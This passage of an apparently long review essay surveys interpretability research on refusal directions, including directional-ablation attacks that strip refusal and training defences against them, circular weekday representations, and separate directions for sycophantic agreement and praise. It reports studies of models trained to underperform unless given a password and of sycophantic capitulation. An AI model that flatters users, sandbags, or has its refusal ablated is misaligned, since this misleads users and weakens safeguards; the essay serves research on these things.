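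Later training can still change the refusal direction considerably. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and found different refusal directions in the two. The fine-tuned model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction worked poorly in the fine-tuned one. A base model can therefore refuse in response to the fine-tuned model's direction even if its own contrast between harmful and harmless prompts gives a different one.

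Pre-training can also affect refusal in ways that appear only after later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six versions of a model that differed in the last stretch of their pre-training data. They refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but at different rates after the same further training on preferences between replies. Whether the number of refusal directions also diverged is unknown, because these results cover only refusal rates.

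### Training that spreads refusal or concentrates it

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) rewrote the whole refusal rather than varying only its first word. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. After single-direction ablation, these models still refused 91 to 97% of harmful requests, while the original versions refused 14 to 21%.

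Abu Shairah and colleagues take this to mean that the longer refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions. Their evidence is that ablation reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by less than in the original models. In the smallest model, the distance fell by 13%, compared with 38% in the original. The ablated direction therefore accounted for less of the gap, but this doesn't show how many directions accounted for the rest.

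The result fits Labunets's hypothesis, because an overview of email spoofing begins differently from one of shoplifting. Another possible explanation is that the signal to refuse develops during the reply, since these models decline only after writing the overview. A direction taken from activations at the end of the prompt could miss that signal. The scoring may also have contributed to the result, because the judge classified replies as safe or unsafe and could have counted a harmless overview as a refusal.

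Timing may matter in the same way when models learn to reason before refusing. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on ordinary example replies, on replies preceded by safety reasoning, and on preferences between replies. The refusal directions differed between methods, and the one from safety reasoning consistently differed most from the others. In Llama and Qwen, its size relative to the activations grew gradually through the layers, while the relative sizes of the other two peaked and then declined.

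Nguyen and colleagues describe refusal as more distributed across layers after reasoning training. A single direction can grow gradually through every layer, so this is not evidence that refusal occupies more dimensions. These models also learn to start their responses with reasoning, which makes a complete refusal signal at the end of the prompt less necessary, especially if the written reasoning carries part of that signal, as Yang and colleagues found.

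Some safety training concentrates refusal instead. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B, although they had expected it to disperse refusal. They compared the model trained this way with the standard chat model and with a version trained on disturbed input vectors, using the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The stable ranks in the table are calculated from the shares they report for the strongest direction.

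| Training | Share along strongest direction | Share along second | Stable rank | Refusal rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Standard | 49% | 5% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Disturbed inputs | 44% | 5% | 2.3 | 38% |

Refusal survived ablation more often where the stable rank was higher, as Labunets would predict, though the gap between the first two rows is within sampling error. The apparent number of dimensions also depends heavily on the measure. Disturbing the activations gave the lowest stable rank but also the only prominent second direction, so by a count of large components it made refusal more two-dimensional.

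Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse in several ways. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, ablated it together with those from all earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. When they ablated all ten directions in the resulting Llama 3 8B, compliance with harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a simpler variant, they ablated only the newest direction during each round. Ablating that model's ten directions raised compliance to 97%.

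The two models differed less clearly when the directions were added one at a time. In each model, five of the ten directions could individually cause it to refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. So the variant also had several directions that could induce refusal, but they did not serve as independent backups. More varied refusal openings probably do not explain the difference, because both models learned from refusals the original Llama wrote.

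Even so, the first model does not necessarily have ten refusal dimensions. Its first five directions were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the other five were barely active on either. The model still refuses with all ten removed, so it must also have a way to refuse that does not depend on them. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a count of directions would miss.

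## Days of the week: a concept arranged in a circle

The refusal experiments do not settle whether the extra directions belong to one concept or to several simpler ones that often occur together. The difference is clearer for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days in a circle, in calendar order, and showed that two models use this arrangement to answer questions. Later work has revised this account, but the days of the week remain the best-studied case of a concept with more than one dimension.

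### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a rule that assigns a point to each input that activates it. A two-dimensional feature assigns points in a plane, but it may just be two one-dimensional features. Its coordinates may be statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Or part of the feature may be absent while the rest is active. For example, if each dog breed has its own direction, a text about a poodle activates the poodle direction and leaves the others at zero, which researchers call a one-hot arrangement.

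A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes reveals either pattern, and irreducible if none does. A circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, and the coordinates constrain each other like this however the axes are turned. No part of the circle lies along a straight line either, since a line meets a circle at no more than two points.

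The definition includes rotation because some features separate into independent parts only after they are rotated. Suppose a model placed the four seasons at equal distances around a circle, and all four were equally common. After a turn of 45 degrees, they would sit at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), just as two independent yes/no features would. Correlated coordinates don't guarantee irreducibility either, because a bell-shaped cloud of points, even a long and tilted one, can always be rotated so that its coordinates are independent.

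Real activations never fit either pattern exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they fit each one. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. A value of zero means the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band laid across the feature's space. The band extends to either side of its centre by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that centre. A high share means part of the feature is often absent.

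The table applies both ideas to perfect, noise-free arrangements in which every value is equally common.

| Arrangement | Does some rotation make the parts independent? | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Four seasons in a square | Yes | 50% |
| Seven dog breeds with one direction each | No | 86% |
| Seven days evenly spaced around a circle | No | 29% |
| A continuous circle | No | 22% |

The breeds score high because, for any given breed's direction, the other six breeds have no component along it. A band across the days can contain only two of the days.

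### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. Two latents could span a circle, but both would have to be active for most days, and training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using many latents at once. The autoencoder is therefore likely to learn more latents that point towards different parts of the circle, with similar directions for neighbouring parts. The researchers clustered latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

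The researchers found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They had picked out the three GPT-2 clusters by eye, then checked how the two indices ranked them among 1,000 clusters. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining the indices, months fell to 105th, so the indices can narrow a search, but people still need to look at the shapes.

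The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the cluster was active, which determined the circle's radius. The weekday cluster therefore varies along at least three dimensions, two of which specify the day.

### Moving a day around the circle

A circular pattern could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?", using every day of the week as the starting point and intervals of one to seven days. They did the same for months.

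| Model | Weekday questions answered correctly | Month questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task, even though it has the circles. The researchers ran their interventions on the other two models.

They took the activation at the word for the starting day and fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If the model used the circle, it should answer as though the question had started from that day. Trying every alternative gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

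In the early layers, setting the point on the circle to a different day shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. It usually worked better than replacing only the first five principal components, perhaps because the remaining components still contained information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

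Averaging the rest of the activation removes any information outside the circle's plane about which day the question named, so this is a demanding test of whether the plane is sufficient. It is weaker evidence about what the model normally uses, since an intact activation may also hold the same information elsewhere.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point to places inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B. The answer depended on the angle, so the regions with the same answer were wedges. This is hard to explain with a single direction, because moving at right angles to that direction would not change the answer, and the regions would be parallel stripes.

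Finally, the researchers repeated the test with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, instead of one fitted to the questions. They measured the original answer's lead over the new one in the model's output, so a lower score means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted plane −2.58. When they applied both planes at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32 and the fitted plane 0.03. The autoencoder's plane, found without reference to the task, therefore worked almost as well at layer 8 and carried over better to layer 6.

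The comparable experiments on refusal are less complete. Steering along different refusal directions can change the reason a model gives for refusing, much as moving the day changes the answer. But the reasons have no known order, and none of the experiments described so far set a position among them while averaging out everything else.

### Seven states around a ring

A circle suggests a quantity that varies smoothly, such as time passing through the week. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) draws a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. Steering along this curve near the end of the network gradually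 changed the probabilities of the different answers.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether points between days on the ring represent anything in the model. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported mainly on Llama. When they steered around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. A small step along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The regions where steering had little effect extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

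Steering at layer 28 instead of layer 2 gave a smooth response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in word probabilities, and few layers remain to turn a smooth change into steps. A smooth response there is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Gupta and colleagues removed the seven words for the days from the output, the stepped pattern became weaker but did not disappear, so having separate words for the days does not fully explain the steps.

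They tested clock time more directly by giving Llama sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Tuesday" with 22 different hours. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the hour shifted the angle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

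They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. The model represents the time of day along a separate direction outside the ring, which runs from early to late. Moving the activation equally far along that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

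Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between days instead express uncertainty about the day. They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. If a model represented uncertainty by averaging, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday. But the activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. At an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite. Distance from the centre therefore seems to reflect confidence, and the angle a choice between days.

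Ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of 32,799 excerpts from web pages. Activations for the same day were so widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, that a plot of them would have made the ring look continuous. But the preceding text had mostly moved the whole ring without turning it, so subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven activations reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius and left seven distinct clusters.

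The sensitivity measurements are the less certain part of this work because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably indicates that a model would normally produce an activation. Weekdays are also a natural candidate for separate states because there are only seven, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

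The revision removes the continuous quantity but keeps the multidimensional arrangement. The average activations for the seven days stayed in calendar order at every layer tested from 2 to 28. Engels and colleagues intervened on whole days, so their results don't depend on what lies between the days. Seven exact points would technically be reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs. But their mixture index of 29% is close to the 22% for a continuous circle and far from the 86% for a one-hot list, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

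### The prompt can change the shape

In larger models, even the order of the days around the ring depends on context. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one. They measured how well the distances between the days' activations matched the scrambled order and the calendar order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the match averaged 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the calendar order.

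The scrambled order appeared in the activations only at the end of the prompt. At the word for the day, the activations still followed the calendar, so the result depends on where in the prompt one measures. The model also used the scrambled order. When David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with that for another, the model named the day that came after the replacement day in the scrambled order.

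The prompt can even replace the ring with another shape. When it described the days as the branches of a tree, the activations grouped by tree level, the circle disappeared, and the effective number of dimensions fell from about four to about two. David and Fomin saw these effects clearly in the Gemma model and in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The calendar ring remained in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 8B did not form the new order at all. Most of the evidence for weekday circles comes from models with about eight or nine billion parameters, so a shape that looks fixed in them may be easier to change in larger models.

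### Curved shapes that sparse autoencoders can miss

Other concepts besides days and months also have curved shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, colours lie on a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle, and ages and temperatures also follow smooth shapes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved arrangements of a model's expectations about numbers. It leaves open whether the result extends beyond numbers, partly because most ideas in ordinary language have no obvious scale to vary along.

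If safety-relevant concepts had such shapes, the usual tools might not reveal them. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active at every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers one region, so one responds to Monday and another to Tuesday. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group of them can represent the whole shape. They trained autoencoders of five types on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. Some latents for years, for example, responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten.

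Clustering latents by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can therefore fail. Latents that together span a shape may be perpendicular, and latents for neighbouring regions may not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues did better by grouping latents according to how often they were active together or excluded each other. Their comparison covered only three known shapes, with three latents for each. When they applied the method to a whole dictionary, it recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

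Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few interpretable shapes. They thought that most might have more than two dimensions, that their clustering method might be too weak to find them, or that few might exist. Separate latents for hate speech, malware and transcription requests could in principle be pieces of a single curved shape, so finding many refusal latents does not show whether refusal is reducible.

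### Refusal types and kinds of sycophancy

No published study seems to have applied the irreducibility test to refusal or sycophancy, so this argument relies only on the definition. In the toy model with refusals at (2, 1) and (2, −1), the first entry is the same for every refusal, and a constant is independent of any other variable. The feature therefore splits into a part shared by all refusals and a part that distinguishes the two types, which makes it reducible even though it occupies two dimensions when measured from harmless prompts.

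Adding more types does not change this if each has its own direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses 11 categories of requests, and most of the requests give a model one main reason to refuse. If every category had a shared component plus one along its own direction, and all were equally common, about 91% of refusals would have no component along any given category's direction, as in the dog breed example. The categories overlap more than this in real models, but if a model can refuse to transcribe a recording without representing any harm, its refusal components can occur separately.

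The same argument applies to sycophancy. A reply can endorse a user's false claim, praise poor work, or do both. If a model represents agreement and praise along separate directions, and either can occur without the other, sycophancy reduces to two simpler features. If the two occurred independently, sycophancy would also be reducible for the other reason, like the seasons in a square.

The directions in a refusal cone are harder to classify. All of them might be active to some degree on every harmful request, so they need not form a mixture. They also need not be statistically independent, even if they are representationally independent, because representational independence concerns the effects of ablating a direction, not which values occur together. Two directions could act through separate routes and still both become more active as requests become more severe. If their activity changed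 in exact proportion, the activations would vary along a single line. To classify the directions, researchers would need to measure how strongly each one is active on a wide range of ordinary prompts.

Refusal could still be irreducible. If requests ranged from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and borderline ones lay to one side of the line between those extremes, the requests would form an arc. Neither coordinate would be zero over a large part of the arc, and no rotation would make the two coordinates independent, even though only harmfulness varied. A contrast set of clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts would not reveal the curve, because it would contain only the two ends of the arc, which always fit on a line.

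### Looking for curves in safety-relevant concepts

There appears to be no published evidence that refusal, sycophancy, deception or situational awareness forms a circle or another irreducible curved shape. Few researchers have studied these four concepts with methods that could detect such a shape.

The most direct attempt is *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* by Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025). They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in six models with up to about three billion parameters. They used principal component analysis and two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tend to keep nearby points together. The nonlinear methods separated the two groups more clearly than principal component analysis did, and in some layers the harmful instructions formed smaller clusters. Hildebrandt and colleagues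 conclude that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional.

The maps only weakly support this. Methods that keep neighbours together can show two groups as compact, separate clusters even when a flat boundary separates them in the original space. The smaller clusters may reflect different topics, and the study does not report that the clusters form a circle. The researchers also did not intervene on any of the structure they saw. In the smallest Qwen model, principal component analysis separated the groups best at the first layer, which suggests a difference in wording more than a decision to refuse.

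Research on truthfulness points towards a simple shape. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Detectors worked best with two to eight dimensions, and classifiers that could use a curved boundary did no better than those with a flat one. Describing the correct and incorrect answers by two or three centres each, instead of one, made detection slightly worse. This is good evidence against a curve that separates the two groups, though each group could still curve in directions that don't help to tell them apart. The truth cones found by Yu and colleagues don't contradict this result, because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a representation can have several effective directions and still be linear.

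Other studies use geometric language to describe something other than a concept arranged in a circle. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes a "rotation" of the direction that separates true from false statements when a model is told to lie. The direction changes from layer to layer, but this does not make truth circular within any layer. *Curved Inference II* (2026) measures how sharply an activation's path bends as it passes through the layers, and states that it does not try to validate deception as an outcome. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when researchers reword the question or add noise to the activations, and proposes that deceptive answers therefore occupy narrower regions, which could have any shape.

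Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used a method that can detect loops directly. It connects points that lie within a set distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records when loops appear and when they fill in. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, inputs with hidden malicious instructions typically produced fewer loops than inputs without them, and those loops formed at larger distances and lasted longer. The study also tested models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The loops it measured belong to the whole cloud of activations, which covers many topics and tasks, so they don't show that any one concept is circular.

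The closest published case is emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 27 emotions in three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and projected them onto a plane whose axes are valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The emotions formed a rough ring, as they do in a well-known model from psychology. The paper measured the ring's roundness as the average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of that distance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.1, and the other two models scored 3.1 and 2.8. A uniformly filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is clear only in Llama 3.1 8B.

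Steering along the arousal axis affected both refusal and sycophancy. In Llama, lower arousal at a moderate strength raised refusal of harmful requests from 86.5% to 93.5%, while higher arousal reduced it to 59.5%. On a set of political questions, agreement with the user's stated opinion fell from 78% to 61% with lower arousal and rose to 84% with higher arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the effect on refusal largely to word choice. Words such as "can't" and "sorry" lie towards the calm and unpleasant side of the plane, so steering that way makes them more likely. Refusal therefore responds to a straight axis in a plane where emotions may form a ring, but nothing in the experiment suggests that refusals form a ring too.

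## Sycophancy: agreement and praise as separate directions

A sycophantic model may agree with a user's false claim, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or flatter the user. These behaviours can change in opposite directions during training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared the base and finished versions of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. The finished version abandoned correct answers under pushback less often (43%, down from 66%) but agreed with users' opinions more often (92%, up from 71%).

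Early steering experiments treated sycophancy as one thing. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues computed a single sycophancy vector for Llama 2 as a difference in means and used it to make the model agree with users more or less often. Yang and colleagues used the same method in 2026, and it gave a working direction in all three of their model families. Each item in their contrast set consists of a user's biography and opinion, a question with two options, and the letter of the option that either matches the opinion or doesn't. A vector computed from these items represents agreement with opinions. The set contains no examples of flattery or of a model giving way after an objection.

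### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a contrast set that separates three behaviours. Two of them are agreeing with the user when the user is right and agreeing when the user is wrong.

| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

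Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who believes it is 6 is genuine agreement. The researchers kept only questions that the model could reliably answer without being given the user's opinion, so that agreement with a false claim would not simply reflect ignorance.

The third behaviour is sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", which was varied independently of whether the claim was true. The users introduced themselves as professors, which made praise for a simple sum clearly excessive. Some replies instead contained a neutral or negative remark, such as "That's a passable question", so that a direction could not identify praise just by detecting a comment about the user.

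Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of statements about subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. For each behaviour and layer, they computed a difference in means on each dataset, using the activation at the end of the reply, and then found the direction that the nine vectors had most in common.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

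Detection changed across layers in the same way. In an early layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a classifier labelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost none as disagreement. In a late layer, it identified 93% of them correctly. Early layers therefore represent whether the reply agrees with the user, and later layers also distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

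### Changing one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the change in the target behaviour and the largest change in any other behaviour, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
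| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate. If both depended on a common tendency to please the user, steering towards praise should also have made the models accept more false claims. The effect on agreement was small in the Qwen models and larger in Llama, but even in Llama it was only a fifth of the effect on praise. However, the measure of praise was artificial. The model completed the words "you are", and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering.

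The table is much weaker evidence on whether the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single direction for general agreement would have produced the same results. Adding it would increase agreement with false claims but barely affect agreement with true ones, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims but barely affect agreement with false ones, which was already near zero.

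A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering, so steering could raise or lower this rate. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by 0.2 points. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. The two directions have different effects on this test, but the effects are small.

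When the user pressed a false assumption over several turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The two directions differed less in how often they made the model reverse its position.

### Agreement and truth as two signals

The split between the kinds of agreement need not involve any signal specific to sycophancy. Suppose the model has one vector, a, for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular one, t, for the reply being true. The four types of reply then have these activations:

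| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | a + t |
| Sycophantic agreement | a − t |
| Correct disagreement | −a + t |
| Incorrect disagreement | −a − t |

If the four types are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives a vector along a − t. The same calculation for genuine agreement gives a vector along a + t. The cosine between the two is

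(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine falls from 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a to 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The measured split could therefore mean that a truth signal (t) grows through the middle layers until it is about as strong as the agreement signal (a).

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's subspace and found that the other behaviours remained detectable in later layers. The two-signal model predicts this, because a + t and a − t are perpendicular when a and t have equal length. Under that model, telling the kinds of agreement apart would still take two dimensions, but the language model would also use both for ordinary true and false statements.

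This explanation is more plausible because the models almost never accepted the false claims on their own, so the researchers had to supply the sycophantic replies in the contrast set. Activations at the end of such a reply may encode that the reply is false without representing any tendency to please the user.

There is some evidence against it for a different kind of sycophancy, in which models abandon correct answers. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the direction for this behaviour overlapped little with known truth directions. They could detect the behaviour in the residual stream, but steering worked best in a few attention heads in the middle layers, so the comparison may not apply to residual-stream directions.

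A general agreement direction does affect both kinds of agreement when neither is at its limit. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama 3 8B to respond to opposite opinions on the same topic. On some topics it agreed with both, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan computed one vector from agreement and disagreement across all kinds of topics and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% from a baseline of 93% on the two-sided topics, and by 14% from a baseline of 96% on established facts.

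The smaller effect on facts fits the two-signal model, since a truth signal could keep the language model agreeing after the agreement signal had weakened. Buchan also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions. But the two-sided topics were mostly preferences and the others were facts such as the shape of the Earth, so the different directions could reflect the difference in subject.

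### Whether the datasets produce the low similarities

As with refusals, low similarities could come from differences between datasets. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that in Llama 3.3 70B, two directions for the same behaviour had a cosine of 0.68 when one came from arithmetic and the other from factual claims. Values somewhat below 1 are therefore normal across datasets, but 0.07 is far lower. The data for all three behaviours also came from the same nine datasets, and the pattern appeared within each one, so dataset differences are unlikely to explain the main result.

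Differences between datasets are harder to rule out as an explanation for separate directions when each kind of sycophancy has its own dataset. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving way on a fact with giving way on an opinion. The assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, then the user pushes back, and the model either gives way or holds its position. The directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

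Steering showed a similar difference between the models. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. Both models received conversations from the same prompt sets, so the prompts alone do not explain why the directions are further apart in Llama. But each model wrote its own final replies, and differences between those replies could have contributed to Llama's low cosine.

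The wording of replies can also affect how effective a vector is. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three vectors for giving way under pushback. The most effective came from replies that included an explicit statement such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", rather than from replies that only changed the answer.

A direction found in a small dataset can also appear to work and then fail on new examples. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer, using activations from just before it responded to the user's pushback. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it, but only 0.53, close to guessing, on new questions. With more data, the best AUROCs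 on new questions were 0.58 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.55 in Llama 3.2 1B. The same method perfectly detected whether the prompt contained pushback.

By contrast, Baez and colleagues' detectors scored above 0.9 on new examples of the same kind as their training data. These detectors used activations from the end of the reply, when the model had already given in to the user or refused to. The two results are compatible because recognising a sycophantic reply is easier than predicting one. Aamir and Bin Adil also used much smaller models and tested only single directions in the residual stream.

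### Where the user's opinion enters

Difference-in-means directions do not show how a stated opinion changes an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers inferred which answers the model preferred at each layer by applying its output step to that layer's activations, a method called the logit lens. The preferences with and without the user's opinion separated around layers 16 to 19.

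Wang and colleagues tested for a causal effect with activation patching, replacing the activation from a prompt containing an opinion with the activation from the same question without it. In Llama, this reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse replacement raised the sycophancy rate to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is almost fully computed. The result therefore shows that the late activation carries the sycophantic answer, but not where the opinion first takes effect.

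Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to compare two ways of changing its answer from, say, D to B. Either the user stated a belief in the wrong answer B, or the researchers swapped the labels so that B became correct. Patching the final token's activation began to undo the user's influence around layer 12, but had almost no effect on the change caused by swapping labels until layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

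A few early attention heads carry the opinion there. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads. So "overridden" is a slightly misleading description of this kind of sycophancy. Wang and colleagues also found that the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when an opinion was present.

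Pushback works differently when the user doesn't propose another answer. Chen and colleagues measured how much each early head contributed to the change of answer under several kinds of prompt. These contributions correlated at 0.73 to 0.86 with those in the original setting when the questions were open-ended, when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, or when the user objected and proposed another answer. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the user asked only "Are you sure?" In that case, several of the heads involved encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

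Different attention heads can still write to the same direction in the residual stream. But the study shows that models use partly different computations when they agree with a false claim and when they give in to doubt expressed without an argument, even though both end in a wrong answer.

### Agreement for different reasons

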